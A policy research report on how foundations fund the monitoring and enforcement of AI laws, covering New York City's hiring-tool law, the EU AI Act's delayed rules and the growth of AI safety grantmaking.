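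The published audits may also make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below this threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the researchers calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

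The law has changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It's unclear whether this reduced discrimination, since the people who replace the software can be biased too.

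Metaxa (2025) and several co-authors, one of them at the ACLU, later collected every public audit they could find, counting 116 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They reported great difficulty finding the audits and extracting information from them. No one can calculate a compliance rate from this count, because the number of employers that needed an audit remains unknown.

### The State Comptroller's audit

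On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that 311 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. More people may therefore have tried to complain than the total of two complaints in two years suggests. DCWP had never looked into why the number was so low.

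The auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential violations, whereas DCWP had found one problem. The potential violations involved issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had barely used the technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, who could have helped.

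The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had published, so outside monitoring gave the city a starting point. But all 32 had posted audits, so the review missed companies that had posted nothing, which seem more likely to be breaking the law.

DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, more help from the city's technologists and checks that companies renew their audits each year. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law makes such evidence very hard to get, and DCWP had declined to look for it.

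Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he reported a budget of about $78.5 million and funding for 181 more positions by 2029. The cases he listed from his first months concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, and none involved hiring software. By November, the law firm WilmerHale was warning companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that DCWP had taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions, and advising them to list their automated hiring tools. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to stress the risk.

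A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The office would have its own complaints website and could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. Job applicants would still have to spot violations before they could report them.

### Drafting, public staff and foundation money

Foundations did pay for monitoring after the law passed. *Null Compliance* credits Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations with supporting the researchers at Data & Society. Siegel Family Endowment and an Annenberg family foundation supported J. Nathan Matias, another researcher. The acknowledgments give no amounts, but the searches themselves cost little. The students did them for extra credit and, at 30 minutes per employer, can't have spent more than about 310 hours on them.

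It is unclear who paid for the original campaign or the 2025 analysis, so Local Law 144 can't show whether the campaign's funders stopped funding the work after the law passed. Some foundations did pay to find out how the new law was working, which critics say funders rarely do.

The larger problem is how the law and its rules are written. Foundations could have funded ten more studies like the Cornell one and still not known how many employers needed an audit. *Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the result, and require all audits to go into one public repository. Outsiders could then check compliance far more easily, and a small grant would pay for much more of that checking.

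More public staff could make up for some of the weak drafting, because DCWP investigators can demand documents, while students can only search websites. But some of the department's failures, such as sending calls to the wrong agency and neglecting the city's own technologists, were management problems that extra investigators alone wouldn't have solved.

Foundations probably left one gap in their funding, the work of turning research into complaints. The state auditors found potential violations in documents anyone could read. An organisation with a lawyer and a statistician could have gone through the same 32 audits and sent DCWP a detailed complaint about each suspected violation. DCWP received only two complaints in two years, so nobody can have done this on any scale. The cost would have been modest, but the benefit is uncertain because DCWP had already looked at the same audits and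 found almost nothing wrong.

### Newer state laws

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the earlier duty to take reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, but still requires disclosure of the use of such tools and record-keeping. A funder that turned to other work after the 2024 vote would have missed the fight over the replacement.

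The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law in court. By June 2026 a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finished writing its rules, according to the legal news site LawFuel. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Outside groups can gather evidence for the attorney general, but they can't bring their own cases under this law.

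They may have more influence while Colorado is writing the rules. "Materially influence" sounds broader than New York City's definition, but its reach depends largely on who decides whether a tool had that much influence. If employers can decide for themselves without showing their reasoning, it will be impossible to tell how many of them Colorado's law covers, as it is in New York City.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws apply to a small number of large developers, so monitors will more easily work out who has to comply. They will find it harder to tell whether a developer follows its published safety plans, because most of the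 evidence is inside the company.

It is unclear whether any foundation is paying outsiders to monitor these four state laws. Monitoring them is not the stated purpose of any of Humanity AI's first pooled grants, though other grants could cover it under broader labels. For example, the foundation support for monitoring Local Law 144 appears in the acknowledgments of an academic paper.

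## Paying for the enforcement of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both hiring software, which New York City also regulates, and the powerful models covered by the newer state laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules were due to apply two years later. The European AI & Society Fund commissioned advice on what civil society would need in the meantime and started a grant programme to pay for some of those needs. The Act is therefore a good test of whether funders keep supporting work on a law after it passes. It also shows the limits of that support, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that mattered most to many of the Fund's grantees.

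### What the Act left open

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, public benefits and migration. Systems with limited risk have only transparency duties, and most others have none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT.

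An organisation's duties also depend on its role. Iwańska and colleagues give the example of a system that scores welfare claimants for risk. If a company sells it to several municipalities, the company is the "provider" and each municipality is a "deployer". If Amsterdam builds the system itself, the city has the duties of both. Anyone who wants to complain has to work out which organisation was responsible for what.

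Legislators left many details for later, so the European Commission had to write guidelines on the bans and on which systems count as high-risk. The provider of a system in a high-risk area can still avoid most of the requirements by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. Loose guidelines could let many hiring tools escape the Act, much as New York's definition let them escape the city's law. The guidelines on high-risk systems were still drafts in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

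Technical standards give people outside government even more influence. If a company follows an official European standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement in the Act. If a standard on bias testing left out disability, a company could follow it and never check for discrimination against disabled people. The Center for AI and Digital Policy warned in its 2023 report for the European AI & Society Fund that standards bodies could exclude civil society and build industry's views into the Act.

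Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights. The European AI & Society Fund calls this provision "relatively weak" and expects some deployers to treat it as a formality. How thorough the assessments are will therefore depend largely on the questions in the official template.

National governments had until August 2025 to choose authorities to supervise compliance with the rules. People can complain to these authorities, but Iwańska and colleagues advised groups to demand that the authorities report back to complainants, which suggests that the Act doesn't guarantee an answer. Other questions, such as how far the national security exemption reaches, would need test cases. Groups could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to strike down parts of the Act, but only with the help of a member state, which Iwańska and colleagues thought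 unlikely.

### Advice from interested parties

In the Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2023 survey, only one of nine organisations felt ready on skills and none felt ready on funding, but all nine called themselves somewhat ready to coordinate with each other. The nine are fewer than half of the 23 organisations the report lists as leading voices on the Act. Because the survey was for a funder, they had little reason to say they had enough money. Their doubts about their skills are better evidence, since few organisations like to admit such a weakness.

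The report warned funders not to move on and asked them to commit for at least three years, until 2026, when it predicted enforcement would begin. Because poor coordination between national authorities had slowed the GDPR, it called for groups to have test cases ready "on day one". It also predicted that industry would try to weaken the Act after its adoption through voluntary agreements with governments. It did not predict that the EU would rewrite the law itself.

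The report also advised funders to let the organisations closest to the political negotiations decide how to use the money. Those organisations knew the subject best, but the advice would favour groups with an office in Brussels over, say, a disability organisation in Athens that had never worked on AI.

Iwańska and colleagues published more detailed advice in August 2024, just as the Act came into force. They asked funders to:

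- pay for coordination between groups, and cover the costs of civil society members who win seats on the Act's advisory bodies
- find technical experts and match them with groups for well-defined tasks
- keep supporting the organisations that had worked on the legislation
- help national groups monitor which authorities governments appoint and whether they are independent
- finance several test cases once the Act applies
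- offer emergency money outside the usual grant rounds

They also wanted somebody to map which groups were already active and which work had funding. That seems a sensible first step, because without a map a funder can't tell whether a new grant fills a gap or pays for something another foundation already supports.

Both reports came from organisations that could benefit from the funding they recommended. Iwańska's organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), later shared a €60,000 grant from the Fund with the Danish Institute for Human Rights to influence the template for fundamental rights assessments, one of the tasks Iwańska's report had identified. The Fund chose the project through an open call, and the reports' advice may still be right, but nobody without a stake in the answer has estimated how much money this work needs. The Fund also has a stake, because it uses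 such reports to raise money from other foundations.

### The Making Regulation Work programme

The European AI & Society Fund acted on the advice fairly quickly. Its *Mid-term Strategy Update* (June 2024) set out plans to raise €10 million for four new programmes. The largest, Making Regulation Work, would get €4 million for implementing and enforcing new laws. The programme's tests of success included whether grantees had developed complaints or persuaded officials to adopt their recommendations. None required a company to change a product or pay a fine. These tests were realistic for 18 months of work, but the programme could meet them without any breach being remedied.

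The first three grantees were the British legal group Foxglove, GFF in Germany and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They shared €370,000 from the European AI & Society Fund, which wanted them to use existing laws against companies and governments and to set an example for strong enforcement of the new Act.

In early 2025 the Fund chose ten projects from 61 applications and awarded them smaller grants, worth about €400,000 in total, for work on the AI Act's implementation. The largest grants were €60,000. Spain's consumer federation CECU received €15,280, which would pay for only a few months of a specialist's time. Several grants went to national coalitions. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, received €48,000 to bring together organisations working on issues such as disability, refugees and children's rights. Two Italian groups planned to work on the choice of a human rights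 authority and on rules for facial recognition.

In June 2025 the Fund announced a third, much larger round of 15 accountability grants. The grants total about €2 million, with up to €200,000 each for projects lasting about a year. The three rounds come to roughly €2.8 million of the planned €4 million.

The Fund's other activities also followed parts of ECNL's advice, as the table shows.

| ECNL's advice | What the Fund has paid for |
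|---|---|
| Coordination in Brussels | €30,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to bring civil society groups and officials together |
| Coordination in member states | Grants to coalitions in Italy, Greece and Spain |
| More technical expertise | The study *Closing the expertise gap*, with Civitates |
| Emergency money | A €10,000 fund for joint action by grantees |
| Test cases | Accountability projects that include litigation, mostly before the Act's main rules apply |

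The emergency fund is small, but several groups used it to work together on facial recognition at Hungary's Pride marches, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). Such cases need quick funding because the police may use the technology within weeks, long before an ordinary grant round would end.

### What 325 proposals revealed

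The Fund received a record 325 proposals for the accountability grants. Applicants asked for €46 million, 23 times what was available, and fewer than 5% succeeded. By comparison, the Digital Freedom Fund supported 18% of its applicants in 2025.

These figures don't prove that there were €46 million of good enforcement projects. The call was open to almost any cause, and 74% of the applicants were social justice organisations whose main work isn't technology. The European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use* reports that most proposals relied on "soft measures", such as writing new ethics frameworks or raising awareness. Only 44% mentioned a legal framework. Most concentrated on governments' use of AI, and few addressed harm from companies' systems. Only 7% explored how to challenge the market power of large technology companies, although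 the Fund had expected many such proposals.

The Fund doesn't know whether applicants avoided the law because it was new to them or because they lacked legal and technical experts. Its call for "bold, adventurous" projects may have contributed too, since it could attract people with ideas for campaigns more than lawyers preparing complaints. Some applicants may also have had good reason to avoid the AI Act, because in early 2025 its bans had only just begun to apply and its high-risk rules were more than a year away.

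Even so, 44% of the 325 proposals is about 143, or more than nine for every grant. A proposal can mention a law without having a case that a court would accept. But if only one in five of the 143 was good, there were still about 29 good proposals, nearly twice the number of grants. So the field lacked both money and skills. More funding would have allowed more legal work in 2025, but the Fund would eventually have run out of projects ready to use the law.

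The 15 winners followed a similar pattern. The European AI & Society Fund's announcement, *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable*, describes 14 of them. AI Forensics planned to use the DSA to get data from platforms. The French legal group Intérêt à Agir received €200,000 to defend people who do low-level work for AI companies, using the GDPR and a law that makes companies responsible for abuses in their supply chains. A coalition in Hungary, Slovenia and Poland would use freedom of information laws to examine public bodies' algorithms, and a Spanish group would investigate how Glovo gets around the country's law on delivery riders.

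None of the 14 descriptions names the AI Act as the project's legal tool. The remaining grantee, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, received €199,978 for an audit framework that draws on "existing regulations", according to the ADAPT Centre's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025). The Fund was paying to enforce other laws that already applied to the same software, which was probably the better choice in 2025. A search for grants to enforce the AI Act might therefore miss these projects.

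### What the projects have produced

The projects' results are harder to trace than their budgets. The European AI & Society Fund says its grantees have won the right to see what is behind AI systems in public services, slowed the spread of data centres and secured safety measures for children who use chatbots. The Fund makes these claims about its grantees as a whole and doesn't link them to the 15 accountability projects. Work on many of these wins must also have begun before those grants, since the Fund says that many of its grantees' court wins in 2025 took years of continuous work.

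One project has clearly moved closer to a legal case. Reversing.works, whose evidence preceded Italy's fine against Glovo, received €80,000 from the Fund to help workers and unions challenge their employers' software. Vink reports that by the winter of 2025 it was building a case against a food delivery platform over its data practices. The Digital Freedom Fund paid for that work, and the two funds may have supported successive stages of one project or two separate projects. Either way, Reversing.works needed a second funder to pursue legal action.

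AI Forensics also had support from more than one source when it studied Grok's sexualised images. Legislators soon used the scandal over these images to add a new ban to the AI Act. The study was only one of many pressures on them, but it shows that monitoring can influence new legislation as well as the enforcement of existing law.

Other results are less visible. In Italy, the Fund's money helped set up a coalition on digital and human rights that now works on joint research and policy. About 20 grantees also meet to share methods, such as how to request data and report harm. This work could improve later complaints, but a one-year grant is too short to show whether it does.

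### Has the Fund moved on?

The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030*, published in January 2026, has grantees "shaping the debate, setting the policy agenda and securing accountability". The first two activities come at the start of the policy cycle, and only the third concerns what happens after a law passes. The list alone is weak evidence of a change of direction, because the earlier strategy had a similar mix. Alongside the €4 million for regulation, it planned €3 million for new political thinking and €1 million for narratives (the stories people tell about what AI is for), so agenda setting was already due to receive as much as enforcement.

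The European AI & Society Fund paid for enforcement first. By the time it had awarded its accountability grants, it had given only €450,000 for new political thinking, to eight research fellowships on market power. In July 2026 it opened *Building Narrative Power*, a €2 million programme on narratives, with twice the amount in the earlier plan. The programme offers up to €150,000 each to at most 15 projects about data centres, jobs and young people. The Fund chose these subjects because opinion research suggests that the public cares about them most. It will decide on the applications in mid-December.

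This looks like a move toward agenda setting, but the Fund has a reason for it that concerns existing laws. Its grantees said the belief that regulation holds back innovation was a major barrier to their work. If politicians who hold that belief can weaken a law before it applies, changing their minds may protect the law better than another legal analysis would. But a campaign about a data centre's electricity use won't help much with a complaint about hiring software.

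The Fund hasn't abandoned enforcement either. The Network of European Foundations, which hosts it, says one of its two current priorities is helping grantees who work on accountability adapt to the changed political situation. The Fund also renewed its support for 14 organisations for two years, partly so that they can see legal safeguards "upheld and implemented" (European AI & Society Fund, *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*).

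These renewals provide 29% less money per year than the previous round. That round gave €1.89 million to 18 organisations over 18 months, or €1.26 million a year, while the new one gives €1.8 million over 24 months, or €0.9 million a year. Some of the difference may come from groups that now get other grants from the Fund. But flexible money allows a group to keep a lawyer while it waits for a law to apply, so cutting it could affect enforcement more than the new narrative programme does.

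Between January 2023 and June 2024, all of the Fund's foundations except Bertelsmann and Isocrates renewed or increased their commitments, and Adessium and MacArthur joined. The number of partners rose from 14 in June 2024 to 17 when the new strategy came out. This counts against the idea that the Act's passage drove funders away, though it covers only their support for the Fund, not their own programmes.

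### The EU reopens the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, two packages of changes to the EU's technology laws, one on the AI Act and the other mainly on data protection. Civil society groups that had been preparing for the Act's main rules suddenly had 300 pages of technical proposals to analyse.

The AI package moved quickly because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments approved it on 29 June, and the changes took effect in late July, days before the original deadline. The table shows the main dates.

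| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

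The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up their national authorities. Companies would have had to follow rules without the standards that explained how to comply. Member states had missed their own deadline, and the rest of the timetable depended on it.

The other reason was political. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the change to a push for competitiveness that EU leaders began in 2024, when they called for a "simplification revolution". The European Commission also presented the proposal as part of a programme to reduce the burden on businesses.

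For people who want to enforce the Act, the delay may in practice last beyond the new dates. A system put on the market before the rules apply can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same version. A company that starts selling a CV-scoring program in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers after December without complying. Software changes often, so the exemption may not protect a product for long, but anyone who complains about the product may first have to show that its design has changed significantly.

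### What the Fund asked of other funders

During the negotiations, the European AI & Society Fund told other foundations in a March briefing, *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), that "the job is not done" on European regulation. It asked them for flexible and predictable grants, support for groups in the member states as well as in Brussels, and money for coordination. It also asked them to help build alliances with groups outside technology, pay for long-term strategy and narratives, and coordinate better among themselves.

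These requests, except for the narratives, are close to what ECNL had recommended before the EU reopened the law. They had become more urgent because groups now had to defend the Act in the new negotiations while still taking part in its implementation. The Fund complained that doing both left groups little time to develop their own ideas. American health advocates had faced the same problem after the ACA passed.

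Staff from EDRi and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, contributed to the briefing, which ends with an invitation to become a funding partner. It concedes that the EU's technology laws are complex and overlapping. But it probably exaggerates when it says that treating more medium-sized companies like small ones would exempt most AI firms from the Act's obligations. The final law gives these companies some easier procedures and priority access to official test programmes, but it doesn't fully exempt them from the high-risk requirements.

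A more serious danger was the Commission's plan to stop requiring providers to register systems in the EU database if they had decided the systems weren't high-risk. Outsiders would then have had no list of companies claiming the exemption, the same problem that researchers faced in New York. ECNL had planned for groups to search the database for systems that providers had wrongly exempted.

The final law kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must give. Civil society groups had campaigned to keep the duty, and the Fund had paid an independent legal academic to identify which provisions they should defend. Other people were also advising legislators, so the groups were not solely responsible for the outcome. This is still the best example from the negotiations of funded work that probably helped preserve an enforcement tool.

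### General-purpose models stay on schedule

The EU didn't postpone its rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which is the only authority for these models, so enforcement didn't depend on 27 governments appointing supervisors.

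The amending law expanded the AI Office's work to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms. If a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, the office should say within four months whether it will. Groups waited a long time for decisions under the GDPR, so even a quick refusal could help by telling them that they have to try something else. The European Union says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

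The delay affects the two streams of AI funding differently. The delayed rules cover hiring, welfare and migration, the main concerns of AI ethics and accountability groups. The rules still on schedule include duties to manage severe risks from the most capable models, the main concern of AI safety groups. Safety groups can therefore press for enforcement now, while many accountability groups have to rely on older laws or the Act's short list of bans.

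A simple administrative explanation is that one office in Brussels can start work before dozens of national ones. Nothing in the EU's stated reasons suggests that safety funders had won the argument. The rules for general-purpose models also matter to groups that don't work on safety. For example, the Fund gave the think tank Open Future €41,375 to work on the copyright provisions, which protect writers and artists.

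### Could more money have prevented the delay?

More funding for civil society probably couldn't have produced the standards on time. Standards bodies set their own timetables, and non-profits are only some of the participants. Extra experts could have helped with the drafting, but their purpose was to stop companies from writing weak standards, so they would also have raised more objections, and a better standard might well have taken longer.

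Funding might have had more effect on the national authorities. Groups could have published lists of governments that were falling behind, briefed journalists and pressed ministers to act. ECNL recommended such monitoring in August 2024, a year before the deadline. The Fund's grants for implementation averaged €40,000 and started only about six months before the deadline. Larger grants in 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for them, would have given groups more time. But a government that doesn't want to pay for a new regulator can ignore a report on its delay, and many governments would have had to move faster to change the result across the EU.

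The EU might have delayed the rules even if the standards and authorities had been in place. The Council of the EU lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including agriculture, defence, chemicals and the environment. Late AI standards can't explain why the EU was also loosening rules on chemicals. The late standards gave legislators a good argument for a delay that many of them already wanted.

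The vote in Parliament also suggests that a few million euros more for civil society would probably not have stopped the delay. If every member who abstained had voted against the package, it would still have passed by 423 to 231, and 97 supporters would also have had to change sides to defeat it. This margin overstates support for the delay itself, because the package also contained the popular ban on sexual deepfakes, but it still seems too large for the extra money to have overcome.

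Funding seems to have influenced the details more than the delay. The registration duty survived, and future grants could help groups use the database, comment on the unfinished standards and check whether each country's authority has enough staff to act on complaints. The new dates make that work more expensive, because groups must keep their experts for at least another 16 months before they can bring a case under the high-risk rules. A foundation that had followed the 2023 advice and committed money until 2026 would have stopped too early. The Fund's own core grants may also end too early. The previous round ended in December 2025, so a two-year renewal would run out in December 2027, the month the rules for hiring software begin to apply.

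## Coefficient Giving and the growth of AI safety funding

The AI safety groups that can already press for enforcement of the AI Act have far more money than the groups waiting for its rules on hiring software. More than half of the safety groups' money comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it chooses grants. These accounts help show whether its method favours new ideas over putting laws into practice.

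### Three criteria and a minimum return

Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are strong on some combination of importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to its *Strategic Cause Selection*. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. A cause is neglected if donors, businesses and governments give it too little attention, and tractable if more money could bring significant progress. Lead poisoning did well on all three. It causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, there are many good ways to prevent it, and philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient launched a fund in 2024.

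Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Coefficient now gives more weight to importance and neglectedness than to tractability. Opportunities for progress can open and close unexpectedly, and some causes that looked hopeless at first have gone well.

Staff also estimate what a grant will achieve for its cost. For global health, they measure benefits in units equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and they count a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets the minimum return, or "bar", at around 2,000 units per dollar, which is about one healthy year for every $50. Open Philanthropy explained when it introduced the method to donors that this bar applies to global health and wellbeing grants. The AI governance team also has a bar, but its call for proposals gives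 no figure.

Coefficient Giving may fund a project that has only a small chance of a huge benefit, an approach it calls "hits-based giving". In an example from its *Hits-Based Giving*, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy's original essay on the subject accepted work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Cari Tuna, one of Coefficient's two main donors, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that governments have to justify their decisions to voters, while foundations are freer to take risks but underuse that freedom. Someone who reasons this way may well conclude that checking whether companies obey a law is the government's job.

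### How a passed law changes the score

Suppose a few donors pay a few researchers to work on a law that would make AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After a country passes the law, its government sets up an office to supervise developers, the developers hire compliance staff, and law firms sell advice. Coefficient counts attention from governments and businesses when it judges how neglected a cause is, so this one now looks more crowded, even if every donor has left. The next dollar seems likely to achieve more in a field that nobody has entered. Coefficient reviews its funds periodically and says it may wind one down, for example if other funders have crowded into the cause.

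Tractability, by contrast, rises once a law passes. Before the vote, a grant could succeed only if somebody drafted a good bill, a legislator sponsored it and a majority passed it. Once the law is in force, a monitor has to find a breach and persuade the authority to act, which is still uncertain but takes fewer steps.

The two effects can cancel out, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose full compliance with the law would be worth 1,000 units, and companies would deliver half of that without outside monitoring. A $1 million campaign that raises the chance of passage by one percentage point is worth 5 units (1% of 500). After the law passes, the same money could pay for monitors with a 10% chance of raising compliance from 50% to 70%. That is worth 20 units (10% of 200), four times as much as the campaign. But if there is a 75% chance that the regulator would have achieved the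 same improvement without them, the monitors' counterfactual impact falls to 5 units, the same as the campaign's.

The case for funding enforcement depends less on whether a law has passed than on what the regulator will do without help. A grantmaker who scores the cause as a whole may miss this. Work on New York City's hiring law looked crowded because it involved professional auditors and many law firms were writing about it, but hardly anyone was preparing complaints. Coefficient says it applies the same three criteria to individual grants, so its method allows for this distinction.

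Coefficient Giving illustrates its estimates with a grant for implementation. A team wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner would do little good unless regulators confirmed its accuracy, used it and reduced the lead in paint on the market. Coefficient multiplied the probabilities of these steps and expected the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. The estimated return was around 6,500 units per dollar, more than three times the minimum.

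Other features of the method count against enforcement. Work on a law that has already passed is more tractable, but Coefficient now gives tractability less weight. Monitors can usually achieve no more than full compliance with the existing law, while an untested idea might lead to something much bigger. Still, a court case that changes how a whole industry behaves could be a "hit", and the value of a past win depends on somebody defending it. Berger projects that reforms won by Coefficient's farm animal team and its grantees will improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over ten years, but only if the reforms stay in place.

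### How much safety funders spend

The table gives Manifund's estimates for seven of the largest AI safety funders. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
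| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

These funders' combined spending would rise from $535 million to about $1.8 billion, though some money may be counted twice because safety funders also give to each other. The estimate for Longview is double its total for the first half of 2026.

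Coefficient's growth is probably smaller than the table suggests, because its 2025 figure covers only the 226 published grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. If the published list contained all of these, about two dozen other grants would make up the remaining $243 million, so the list is probably far from complete. Berger also warned in the letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff would be spending time creating new organisations.

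The European AI & Society Fund made ten grants for implementing the AI Act and 15 for accountability in 2025. They came to about €2.4 million, less than a hundredth of Coefficient's published AI grants that year. But the fund provides only a small part of all ethics funding. EDRi's income alone was slightly higher that year, and many of the fund's grantees also receive money directly from the foundations behind it. American foundations spend far more, including the ten that together promised an average of $100 million a year through Humanity AI. Safety funders have perhaps ten times as much money as ethics funders, or somewhat more.

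AI safety funding is also less secure than its size suggests. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Anthropic has since gone public, so the value of its employees' charitable pledges now depends on its share price.

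This dependence matters particularly for enforcement because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which the EU can now fine. The foundation may still support independent monitoring, but it has an obvious conflict of interest if the monitors prepare a case against OpenAI.

### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026. The call covered six areas, including law, international governance and policies for AI companies. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff wanted more time to look for critical gaps themselves and fill them. Coefficient still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow in 2026, and it will probably open more calls later.

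In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began searching for people to start AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* tells them that there are critical problems "that no one owns". The reason for the search, according to Berger's letter, is that a new organisation takes much more staff time per dollar at first but can later use far larger grants.

This shift favours new organisations but not necessarily new ideas, since a new organisation could audit AI companies or check their safety plans against the law. Coefficient also continues to support many of the organisations it helps to start. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a training programme that became MATS, which began with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time.

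The shortage of staff time may hurt enforcement more than any preference for novelty. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At the Digital Freedom Fund's average of about €33,000 per grant, the grantmaker would have to approve hundreds of legal projects. In its call, Coefficient preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects go to other funders. Few lawsuits over digital rights cost that much, so a strong case could be too small for Coefficient to consider. Coefficient could instead give a large sum to a specialist legal fund, as it already does in global health with GiveWell, which finds and recommends charities.

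### What a sample of grants paid for

The table sorts nine awards from Coefficient, made between 2021 and 2026, by their main purpose.

| Main purpose | Recipient and work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Redwood Research | $36 million |
| Technical research | University of Illinois, methods for auditing models | $615,000 |
| Technical research | Owain Evans's team, models' awareness of their situation | $409,000 |
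| Policy ideas and analysis | Epoch AI, general support | $22.7 million |
| Policy ideas and analysis | Epoch AI, public tracker of data centres | $2.7 million |
| Policy ideas and analysis | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $442,000 |
| Implementation | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, risk frameworks and standards | $713,000 |
| Implementation | AI Standards Lab | $200,000 |
| Implementation | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, standards | $25,000 |
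| Enforcement | None | $0 |

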